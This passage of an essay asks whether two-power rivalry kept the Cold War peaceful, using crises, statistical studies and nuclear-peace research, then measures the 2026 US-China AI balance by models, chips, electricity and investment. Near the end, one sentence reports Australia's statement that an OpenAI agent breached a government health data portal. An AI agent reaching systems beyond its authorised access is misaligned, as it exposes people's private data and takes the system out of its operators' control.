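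Israel decided differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to back a more determined secret weapons programme. Syria did not retaliate when Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States and Iran were in conflict again by March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A preventive attack may gain time, as in Syria, or strengthen the target's determination and lead to more fighting.

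*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks and plans for attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. Most of the actual attacks happened during wars already under way. Fear of a particular enemy seems to matter as well as the size of the expected shift in power, which fits the RAND study's attention to whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway.

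The United States could find all three warning signs in its relations with China today. It could also have found them in 1964, eleven years after the two countries had fought in Korea, but it chose not to attack. In 1969 the Soviet Union raised the idea of striking China's nuclear facilities with American officials, but did not carry out a strike. China had nuclear weapons by then, as both leading AI states do now, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel and the United States bombed them.

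The record gives some reason to expect restraint, and it fits RAND's low estimate better than the gloomier forecasts. But American leaders in 1949 and 1964 could expect to keep deterring the Soviet Union and China after their first nuclear tests. A government that believed a rival's AI would soon be able to disarm it could not count on deterrence.

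## Whether bipolar rivalry restrained the superpowers in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years and never openly went to war with each other. Waltz and Mearsheimer attribute much of this to the two-power structure, and their argument depends on being right about the Cold War because they have almost no other modern case. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who gave the period its name in *The Long Peace* (1986), didn't think anybody had planned it. He wrote that the countries of the postwar era had "lucked into" their international system, a phrase Graham Allison later quoted in *Foreign Affairs*.

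### Unwritten rules

Gaddis thought a two-power system was easier to run than Bismarck's alliances in the 1870s and 1880s because it did not need exceptional statesmen. The United States and the Soviet Union were also far apart and traded little, so they had few direct quarrels. He also credited nuclear weapons with much of the restraint. A 2011 essay in E-International Relations, a website for students of the field, quotes his remark that they forced leaders every day "to confront the reality of what war is really like". From the early 1960s, satellites let each government count the other's missiles, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare.

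According to Gaddis, the two governments gradually developed rules that neither of them wrote down:

- Respect the other side's sphere of influence. The United States condemned the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 but sent no troops.
- Avoid direct fighting. Each superpower fought the other's allies, but neither openly fought the other.
- Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using them.
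- Prefer a strange but predictable arrangement to a sensible but uncertain one. Western troops stayed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, and the American navy kept its base in communist Cuba.
- Leave the other side's leadership alone. Neither government tried to exploit the confusion after Stalin's death in 1953 or Kennedy's assassination in 1963.

Gaddis inferred his rules from events, so it is hard to tell whether governments were following a rule or making separate decisions. Washington had a simpler reason not to fight for Hungary, since the Soviet army was already there in strength. Khrushchev broke the rule on spheres of influence when he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, a review of his 1987 book of essays, points out that much of the foreign policy establishment had accepted similar ideas a decade earlier, as the reasoning behind détente.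 Some of the rules may therefore have been a policy that governments could drop, and relations worsened sharply after 1979.

### Learning from crises

The American and Soviet governments learned restraint slowly, and several times they nearly abandoned it. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The American military governor in Germany, Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy through, but President Truman supplied the city by air instead. Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes without shooting them down. Each side left the other to decide whether to fire first, and Stalin ended the blockade after eleven months.

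Soviet and American airmen killed each other in the Korean War, and both governments hid it. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew against American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Washington found out but kept quiet because publicity might have created pressure to widen the war.

A new crisis over Berlin began in 1958, when Khrushchev gave Western troops six months to leave. He let the deadline pass, and in August 1961 East Germany began building the Wall. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the standoff through a private channel, and the tanks withdrew a few metres at a time.

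The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the most dangerous of these confrontations. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites, but he blockaded the island instead. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret one to take American missiles out of Turkey. Both leaders wanted to avoid war, but they did not control everything their forces did. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. The same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

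Having only one main enemy to watch did not keep Washington from badly misjudging Soviet forces in Cuba in 1962, though Waltz expected two rivals to misjudge each other less than several would. Washington estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops when there were some 40,000, and it did not know that they had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, he would have unknowingly sent soldiers against those weapons.

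Communication was also slow. American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, at first a pair of teleprinters, and they used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when both had fleets in the eastern Mediterranean. In 1972 they signed three more agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept missile defences so small that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for warships and aircraft that shadowed one another.

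The arms race continued anyway. The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several and their arsenals kept growing. The treaties improved crisis stability by making a first strike less attractive, but did much less for arms-race stability. Crises also continued. In October 1973, when a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel broke down, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone, and Washington put its forces around the world on higher alert. The United States also pressed Israel to spare a surrounded Egyptian army, which is how Waltz thought a superpower would treat a smaller ally.

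Much of this history counts against explaining the superpowers' restraint by the number of powers alone. There were two superpowers in both 1961 and 1972, so bipolarity cannot explain why they handled each other more carefully in 1972. By then both had satellites and forces that would survive a first strike, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Having a single, lasting opponent may still have made it possible for each to learn this caution, as Mearsheimer argued.

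### The war scare of 1983 and the accidents

Restraint weakened again in the early 1980s. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. That reasoning made sense against an enemy with a thousand land-based missiles, but he would have found the warning harder to dismiss if the enemy had owned only a few dozen.

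In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert and readied nuclear bombs for them. Neither side used the hotline, which had existed for twenty years. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was, and some think the alert was a precaution by officers who did not expect an attack. Even if they are right, two governments with decades of experience of each other had misread what the other feared.

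Accidents were a separate danger. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to compare two theories. One holds that good organisations can run hazardous technology almost without failure. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan had expected the first theory to fit the records better, but the second did.

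In one of his cases, from the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The safety system had spread the error from one base to another. In 1979 a training tape produced a convincing picture of a full Soviet attack on the screens of the American air-defence command. Officers checked the radars directly and found nothing.

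These incidents had little to do with the number of great powers, but they matter here because a peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how risky a period was. Suppose the chance of war between the superpowers was the same in each of the 44 years from 1947 to 1991. If that chance was 1 per cent a year, they had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding war throughout. At 2 per cent a year the chance of avoiding war was 41 per cent, and at 5 per cent it was still about 10 per cent. The Cold War record is therefore consistent with either a fairly safe system or a dangerous one and some luck.

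### The wars elsewhere

The superpowers did much of their fighting in other countries. The political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by the Stimson Center, observed that peace between the great powers coexisted with an extremely large number of wars in the Third World. Estimates of the deaths in these wars are rough because they include civilians whom nobody counted at the time.

| War | Superpower involvement | Estimated deaths |
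|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops, Soviet pilots and arms | 2.5 to 3 million |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | American troops, Soviet arms and advisers | 1.5 to 3.5 million |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet troops, American arms | 0.5 to 2 million |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | American and Soviet arms until the early 1990s | 0.5 million or more |

All four wars had local causes, and some would have happened without the superpowers. Angola's continued for a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. But foreign arms and troops made the wars longer and deadlier. Chinese soldiers also fought in Korea in enormous numbers, so the claim that the great powers stayed at peace depends on whether one counts China as a great power in 1950.

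The *stability-instability paradox*, which Glenn Snyder described in his 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, is one explanation for this pattern. If two states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. Suppose a government values a limited victory at 10 and a nuclear war at minus 10,000. If it sees a 0.2 per cent chance that a small war will become nuclear, the expected loss is 20, so it stays out. If firmer deterrence lowers its estimate to 0.05 per cent, the expected loss falls to 5 and the small war looks worthwhile.

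The paradox holds only while leaders think escalation is unlikely. If they thought small wars often led to nuclear war, they would avoid small wars too. The paradox also fits the invasion of Afghanistan better than the Korean War, because the two sides did not yet deter each other equally when the Korean War began. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb less than a year earlier and had no dependable way to hit the United States.

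Waltz explained the same wars differently, since he expected two powers to overreact to events in distant places. Cold War history is not enough to tell whether his account or Snyder's is right, because both predict large superpower efforts in minor countries and no direct war between the superpowers. Their predictions differ for nuclear states that are not the world's two leading powers, and India and Pakistan have since provided a test.

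### Statistical studies of polarity and war

Scholars have also tried to settle the question by counting wars over a much longer period. The best-known early attempt is *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972), by J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. They worked for the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars and national power. At roughly five-year intervals they measured each major power's share of population, city population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and soldiers. They then calculated how unequal the shares were with an index called CON:

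CON = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here *s* is a state's share and *n* is the number of major powers. The index is 0 if all have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. For shares of 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the squared shares add up to 0.335. Subtracting 0.2, dividing by 0.8 and taking the square root gives 0.41.

Singer and his colleagues compared this index, and how fast the shares were changing, with the amount of war that followed. They measured war in nation-months, so ten months of fighting between two major powers counted as twenty. They wanted to know whether a clear hierarchy or near-equality keeps the peace better.

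In the nineteenth century, the major powers fought more when power was more concentrated, but in the twentieth century they fought less when it was. Each half of the study had fewer than twenty observations, so one or two big wars could change the result. Only a few of the twentieth-century observations came from the Cold War, and nuclear weapons existed during all of those few.

The index also gives two equal powers and five equal powers the same score, a CON of 0, so it cannot distinguish Waltz's ideal system from Deutsch and Singer's. The Cold War scored higher only because the data set also counted Britain, France and later China as major powers, though they were much weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union. CON is therefore a better test of Wohlforth's claim that clear inequality prevents war than of whether two powers are safer than five.

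Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, separated the number of major powers from the inequality between them. He found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. This curve could explain why concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth, if most nineteenth-century readings lay on its rising part and most twentieth-century ones on its falling part. But Wayman found that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, and Mansfield's curve predicts few wars at that level. The curve may still be right about the number of wars, since the Second World War counts as one war regardless of its death toll.

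The evidence on alliances is just as divided. Wayman found that when the major powers' blocs loosened from one measurement to the next, less war followed in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48) and somewhat more in the nineteenth (0.31). The twentieth-century correlation, the stronger of the two, accounts for about a quarter of the variation in war. He suggested that nineteenth-century governments may have left their alliances to keep their options open when they saw a war coming, in which case the danger of war loosened the blocs. Based on his twentieth-century results, he recommended two leading powers with loosely aligned allies, which partly agrees with both Waltz and his opponents.

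Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's results for the same century suggest the opposite. In a 1975 study he counted the possible pairings between blocs and found that a rise in their number was associated with more war over the next five years. Wayman reports the correlation as 0.52. The two scholars measured blocs differently. When Wayman compared nine measures of bloc formation, including his own, he found that some pairs of them moved in opposite directions, so a researcher can reach either conclusion depending on the measure chosen.

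Bueno de Mesquita came to doubt that polarity has any steady effect on war. In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), he proposed that uncertainty comes from changes in the international system rather than from its structure. He also rejected the common assumption that all leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way. A cautious leader who doesn't know which states will join a war stays out of it, while a leader willing to take risks may attack. Greater uncertainty could therefore bring peace in one decade and war in the next, depending on which kind of leader held office.

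*Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict* (1988), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, compared two kinds of explanation for conflicts between European states since the early nineteenth century. One used features of the whole system, such as the number of poles. The other used what each government in a pair could expect to gain or lose by fighting the other. Incentives within the pair predicted conflict, but the paper found no good evidence that the structure of the system constrained leaders' choices. This weakens both the argument that bipolarity is more stable and the argument that multipolarity is. Polarity could still affect what each government expects to gain, for example by changing who would come to its enemy's aid.

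A bargaining model that Powell (1996) published in *World Politics* might explain why the studies keep disagreeing. In the model, the risk of war depends on whether the existing division of territory and influence matches the balance of power. Two equally strong states that divide these equally have little to fight about, but if one holds four-fifths, the other has a strong reason to demand more. A state four times as strong as its neighbour could hold the same four-fifths quite safely. Studies that measure only the distribution of power don't account for how territory and influence are divided.

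Nilsson found that wars last longer when there are more poles. He used a hazards model, which estimates the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next interval, and tried it with five measures of polarity. The finding does not show which system has fewer wars between great powers. Most of his bipolar years were also nuclear years, so the shorter wars may partly reflect governments' fear of nuclear escalation rather than bipolarity itself.

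Singer (1981), in *Accounting for International War*, reviewed the field and described the findings on structural variables such as bipolarity as contradictory. He had argued in 1964 that a system of several powers was more stable, and had led the project that gathered the data. Almost forty years after the original study, James Lee Ray and Patrick Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, were still asking whether the concentration of power had any connection to war.

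### Whether the long peace could be chance

The long peace of the Cold War may not need a special explanation. Jack Levy's *War and Peace* puts the average over the past five centuries at one great-power war per decade, although such wars became much less frequent over time. At that rate, or a 10 per cent chance each year, the odds of 44 years without a great-power war would have been about 1 in 100, which would be strong evidence that something had changed. But the century before 1914 had only four wars between great powers, or about 4 per cent a year, and at that rate the odds are 1 in 6. Great-power wars also come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than they would be if the risk were the same every year.

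The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the question more carefully in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained his method again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The data fit an old idea of Lewis Fry Richardson, whose arms race equation Deutsch and Singer used. Richardson thought that new wars begin at random but at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a *power law*, in which small wars are common and enormous ones are rare but never negligible. Clauset estimates that wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

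That pattern makes trends very hard to see. A world with a constant risk of war will still have long quiet stretches, occasionally broken by a catastrophic war. Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003.

Clauset then built thousands of artificial histories that kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drew the size of each war at random from the actual sizes. The risk of a large war stayed constant in these histories, yet 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before chance could be ruled out by the usual statistical standard. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades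 shorter.

Clauset's result is also a problem for every theory of polarity. The period he studied includes more than a century with several great powers, the whole Cold War and a dozen years of American dominance. If any of those systems had made large wars several times more or less likely, the effect should have been visible. Clauset accepts that the overall production of wars may have changed after 1945, but argues that any change cannot have been dramatic.

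His test covers every kind of interstate war, however, so a system that stopped the great powers fighting each other while other states fought as before might barely affect the result. The method also needs a great deal of evidence to detect a change. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) looked for a break in the same series, using wars of all sizes rather than only the largest. They found that battle deaths per war probably fell, and that 1950 was the most likely turning point. That date cannot show what caused the change, because by 1950 there were two superpowers and both had tested nuclear weapons.

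### Two powers or nuclear weapons

The main obstacle to learning from the Cold War is that the only modern system with two great powers began within a few years of the invention of nuclear weapons. In a 2000 article, Waltz described the arrival of nuclear weapons as perhaps the greatest change in history in how states provide for their own security, and he distinguished such changes from changes in the number of great powers. By his own account, then, the peace had two possible causes, and both were present for almost all of the Cold War.

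The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons, because they remembered the Second World War and were broadly satisfied with what they had gained from it. The period from 1945 to the late 1950s gives his view some support, because the Soviet Union could do little nuclear damage to American cities and the two sides still avoided war over Berlin. The same period supports the bipolar explanation about as well, but it is short, and both countries were recovering from or remembering a war that had killed tens of millions.

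One way to separate the causes is to look for rivals that had one and lacked the other.

| | Both had nuclear weapons | At least one did not |
|---|---|---|
| The two leading powers of their system | United States and Soviet Union from 1949: crises, no open war | Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, arguably Britain and France: repeated major wars |
| Other pairs | China and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan: limited fighting | European great powers before 1945: long peaces and two world wars |

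Pairs of leading powers without nuclear weapons have often fought. Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC. Rome and Carthage fought three wars between 264 and 146 BC. The first began with a dispute over Messana, a city in Sicily, and the last ended when Rome destroyed Carthage. The Stimson Center also treats Britain and France in the eighteenth century as a bipolar rivalry. They fought in the 1740s, in the Seven Years' War and over American independence, then almost without a break from 1793 to 1815.

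Defenders of bipolarity can dispute each case. Wayman, for instance, does not count Athens and Sparta as a two-power system. Athens needed the navy of Corcyra, a friendly island state, and Sparta needed the wealth of Corinth, so a quarrel between Corcyra and Corinth drew Athens and Sparta into war. In Waltz's two-power world, no ally matters that much. Britain and France were not the only powers in Europe, since they shared it with Austria, Russia and Prussia. Rome and Carthage are harder to dispute, although Macedon did join Carthage in 215 BC. But if so few historical pairs were truly bipolar, there is little evidence that true bipolarity is peaceful.

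Ted Hopf's *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) made a more controlled comparison between Europe before 1521, when several powers competed, and the decades after, when he counted the Habsburg and Ottoman empires as the two poles. Europe became only slightly more stable. Hopf thought that the balance between attack and defence mattered more than polarity. But in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon found that European wars were less frequent when attackers had greater advantages, the reverse of what most theorists expect.

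Nuclear states have also fought each other outside the superpower rivalry, but on a small scale. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. Dozens of Soviet soldiers died, and the Chinese losses remain disputed. In September the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport, and the fighting did not resume on that scale. The Soviet Union held back even though China had only a small arsenal and could not be sure that any of it would survive an attack.

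India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting within a year. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India lost more than 500 soldiers retaking most of the positions, but kept its aircraft on its side of the line. US President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw its remaining soldiers. By many counts the fighting killed more than a thousand soldiers, the usual threshold for a war.

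India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and over four days the two sides used missiles, drones and aircraft against each other. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, which it had not attempted in the 1999 Kargil war. The fighting killed far fewer people than Kargil and stopped sooner, but it came closer to the forces a nuclear state most wants to protect.

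These clashes suggest that nuclear weapons can limit a war without two superpowers, since India and Pakistan have never been the leading powers of the international system. They also favour Snyder's explanation for small wars over Waltz's, because Pakistan's operation in 1999 had nothing to do with a global contest between two poles. Pakistani planners seem to have expected that India would not dare to widen the war. But India and Pakistan are each other's main enemy, as the superpowers were, so a defender of Waltz could call South Asia a small two-power system. Outsiders also helped to end both conflicts, whereas no outsider was strong enough to do that for Washington and Moscow.

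Statistical studies disagree about whether war is less likely between two states that both have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Robert Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war becomes far less likely between such states, while smaller clashes become more likely. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) reworked the analysis and found no significant effect on either. There have been few pairs of nuclear states and hardly any wars between them, so the result can depend on how a researcher treats the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan.

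Waltz himself moved towards the nuclear explanation. In 1993 he remarked that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity of a two-power world. This weakens his earlier argument that two powers are safer because each can easily judge its opponent. If nuclear weapons provide that clarity among several powers as well, having only two is a much smaller advantage. According to an essay in E-International Relations, soon after finishing his theory Waltz came to see nuclear weapons as virtually ruling out war between their owners, whatever else those states possessed. On that view, bipolarity explains little of the superpowers' restraint after about 1960.

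He could still defend part of his original argument. Nuclear weapons make deliberate war less attractive, but they do not remove false alarms, reckless allies or confusion about who launched what, and each of these might be more common with more nuclear powers. The Cold War cannot show whether this is true, because for most of it only two states had arsenals large enough to destroy each other.

### What would settle the question

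The evidence best supports the claim that two nuclear-armed rivals can avoid a major war for decades and learn to manage their rivalry. It gives much less support to the idea that two powers are safer than several for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimates that a firm statistical answer would require waiting 100 to 140 years, though he thinks a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait. Archives can help sooner, because the competing theories predict different reasoning by leaders. If leaders backed down because they feared nuclear war, they should have talked about that fear often in private, as Kennedy did in his recorded meetings and Khrushchev did in his letters during the Cuban crisis. If the two-power structure mattered separately, the records should also show leaders acting quickly because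 no other state would act for them, or overruling allies because they could do without them. American conduct over Suez in 1956 fits that pattern. But historians would need to find the same reasoning in crises where nobody was thinking about nuclear weapons, and those are rare after 1949.

China may soon provide a better test. It had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and its arsenal was growing quickly, though the United States and Russia each still had over 5,000. If China's arsenal approaches theirs, there will be three large nuclear powers for the first time. Waltz's 1993 remark implies that three should be nearly as safe as two. His older argument would look stronger if crises among the three brought shifting alignments and uncertainty about who was threatening whom.

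The lesson for the transition to advanced AI depends on which explanation is right. If nuclear weapons kept the peace, the United States and China already have the same protection, and a third AI power would not remove it as long as retaliation remained certain. If learning kept the peace, the two countries would also need enough time to learn.

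## How AI power is divided among states in 2026

Waltz's argument applies to AI only if two states lead in it, and Deutsch and Singer's only if several do. The plan for a leading bloc requires one side to have a lead worth keeping. Scholars disagree about which of these describes the distribution of world power in general. For AI, the answer depends on whether one counts models, chips, power stations or researchers.

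### The general balance of power

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world remains unipolar. Military figures give this claim some support. According to the Munich Security Conference, the United States has at least 128 bases in more than 50 foreign countries and accounts for almost 40 per cent of the world's defence spending. China, in second place, spends less than half as much.

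In *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018), Øystein Tunsjø argues that the world is bipolar because China has narrowed the gap with the United States and widened its lead over the third-ranked state. He thinks this is true even if China never draws level with the United States. Randall Schweller and Jennifer Lind also see two poles. India is the state most likely to become the third pole, but its defence spending is only about a third of China's and its GDP is less than a quarter of China's.

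The Stimson Center argues that the world is in "unbalanced" multipolarity, partly on the grounds that the two Cold War camps' share of world GDP fell from 88 per cent in 1950 to 57 per cent recently. But these shares are for groups of countries, and the remaining 43 per cent is divided among many countries, none of which comes close to the United States or China. The decline is better evidence that two blocs could no longer run the world economy by themselves than that a third great power exists.

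Nobody made these counts with AI in mind, and a state can rank very differently in AI than it does overall. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and most respondents to the Munich Security Conference's surveys call it a great power, but no Russian company trains models near the frontier.

### Models

The most quoted comparison of American and Chinese models is in the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

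The 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026) gives the two ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance. A 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. China has caught up a great deal on this test since May 2023, when GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Voters would then have preferred GPT-4 at least 85 per cent of the time.

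The percentage means little, because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the American lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. The test also measures what ordinary users like rather than which model could break into a guarded network, work unsupervised for days or speed up AI research, and those abilities matter much more to the balance of power. It covers only models that the public can try, while a developer may keep its strongest system private or offer it only to a few customers. Both countries have also released newer models since March.

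Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Its index combines many tests, including some harder than Arena's. The estimate is compatible with the Arena results, since a model can be almost as good at everyday questions and still be months behind on the hardest tasks. A seven-month lag would matter far more if capabilities advanced in sudden leaps than if they improved gradually.

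The lead has also shifted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came within 0.4 per cent of the best American model in February 2025, according to CIW. American developers produced 50 notable models that year, and Chinese developers produced 30. No other country competes with these two at the frontier, so the world is bipolar by this measure.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. daily.dev (2026), summarising the Stanford index, puts the gap between closed and open models at 3.3 per cent, only slightly more than the gap between American and Chinese models. A government with enough chips can therefore run a model near the frontier without having trained one. It would still depend on the developer to publish the next model, and the developer could stop.

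### Computing power and chips

The American lead is much larger in the hardware that models run on. MeriTalk (2026), citing the Stanford index, reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. This figure ignores size, so a building with 100,000 AI chips counts the same as a small one that hosts company websites. Parrack's estimate that the United States has about nine times China's computing power is a better guide.

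Private investment in AI is also far larger in the United States, at $285.9 billion in 2025 compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to daily.dev's summary. These figures leave out government money, which plays a larger part in China, so the true ratio is probably well below 23 to 1. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with much less computing power and money. They may use both more efficiently, or they may save a good deal by copying, as Anthropic alleges.

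The American lead in computing power depends on factories outside the United States. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres. TSMC needs Dutch machines, and its chips are used with memory chips made largely in South Korea. A war over Taiwan would cut off most of American companies' supply of new chips, though they could still use the ones they already own. China would lose less, because export controls already keep it from buying TSMC's best chips.

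Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines. Speaking in November 2026 about the chips that Washington does allow China to buy, Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind". The best of these chips is Nvidia's H200. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent had an interest in presenting the controls as a success. If Beijing is turning down better foreign chips to create a market for domestic ones, it is accepting a weaker position now for more independence later.

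China has leverage earlier in the supply chain. It refines most of the world's rare earths, and in May 2026 the American government was still trying to relieve shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Each side can therefore restrict supplies the other needs. A mineral shortage can stop a factory within months, while a shortage of advanced chips slows AI development for as long as it lasts.

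### Electricity and people

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the United States generated about 4,400. Chinese data centres can therefore make up for weaker chips by running more of them, although this uses more power for the same work. The approach works only if China can make enough chips. In the United States, power is often scarcer than chips, and companies wait years for a grid connection to run chips they could buy immediately.

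The United States and China have most of the world's AI talent, but fewer researchers now move to the United States. According to daily.dev, arrivals have fallen 89 per cent since 2017. American companies can still hire from the large pool of researchers already there. A fall in arrivals would affect a country that depends on foreign researchers slowly, perhaps too slowly to matter if the transition is short. China leads in the number of AI publications and patents, though Stanford HAI finds that American patents have more influence.

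The effective number of powers, calculated for these two countries alone, depends heavily on how AI power is measured. It is 2 if they are equal and falls toward 1 as either gets further ahead.

| Measure | United States | China | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 1.7 |
| Computing power (ratio) | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
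| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 1.1 |

AI power in 2026 is probably best described as a lopsided two-power system whose leader relies on other countries' factories. It looks bipolar when measured by models but close to unipolar when measured by computing power. Several smaller countries hold positions in chipmaking that neither leader can yet replace, but they are not poles, because each controls only one step and could not build frontier AI alone.

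A state's models show what it can do today, while its computing power has more to do with how many copies it can run and how fast it can build the next generation. Both Washington and Beijing therefore have reason to think time is against them. The American lead in models has shrunk since 2023, but American companies are buying chips on a scale that China cannot match. Copeland's theory applies even if only one state fears decline, and in this case both could.

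### Companies and their governments

Companies build nearly all of these models, so the frontier looks multipolar if one counts developers but bipolar if one counts states. A company's model adds to a state's power only to the extent that the government can use it or stop others from using it.

Governments and their countries' AI companies often have different interests. Nvidia has argued for selling more chips to China, while the US government has restricted the sales. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights win users abroad, but they also let American competitors study their work. The Chinese government has more ways to make a company obey than the US government does, but it still has to understand what a developer has built when it gives that developer orders.

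Companies also hold the information that governments would need in a crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before either could warn the other about them. The same article mentions Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In that case, an American company caused trouble for an American ally without any decision by the US government.

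### Blocs that overlap

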